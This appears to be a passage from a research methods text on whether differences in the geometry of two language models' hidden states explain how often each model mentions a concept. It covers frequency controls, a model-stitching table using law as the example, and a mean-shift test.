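$S(c,j)$ is the cosine between the mean-centered hidden states for concepts $c$ and $j$ at a layer chosen in advance, and $p(c)$ is the share of open-ended texts that mention $c$. A high $g_c$ means that the concept's similarities to other concepts differ between the two models, and a high $s_c$ means that one model mentions the concept much more often than the other. If geometry explains emphasis, concepts with a high $g_c$ should tend to have a high $s_c$.

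Rare concepts could produce a misleading correlation, because chance has a larger effect on both their vectors and their counts. A concept that appears in 0.1% of texts would appear about 16 times in 16,000 texts, and that count would typically vary by about four from one sample to the next. The researcher should therefore compare concepts of similar frequency, and check that the differences exceed those between models trained in the same order from different seeds.

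A correlation would not establish the cause, so the next step would be to combine the first half of one model with the second half of the other. Suppose model A mentions law in 5% of its texts and model B in 1%. The table gives the expected results for two simple explanations.

| First half | Second half | If the hidden states are responsible | If the readout is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5% | 5% |
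| A | B | 5% | 1% |
| B | A | 1% | 5% |
| B | B | 1% | 1% |

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between. The combined models might also need a linear map between their halves, as in model stitching. If that map included a constant offset, it would give the converted states the same average as the states they replaced, erasing any uniform difference in how strongly the two models activate legal concepts.

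That side effect suggests a final test, similar to the one proposed for base and chat models. Researchers could shift model B's hidden states so that their average matches model A's. If model B then mentioned law as often as model A, the difference would come from how strongly the models activate legal concepts rather than how they arrange them.
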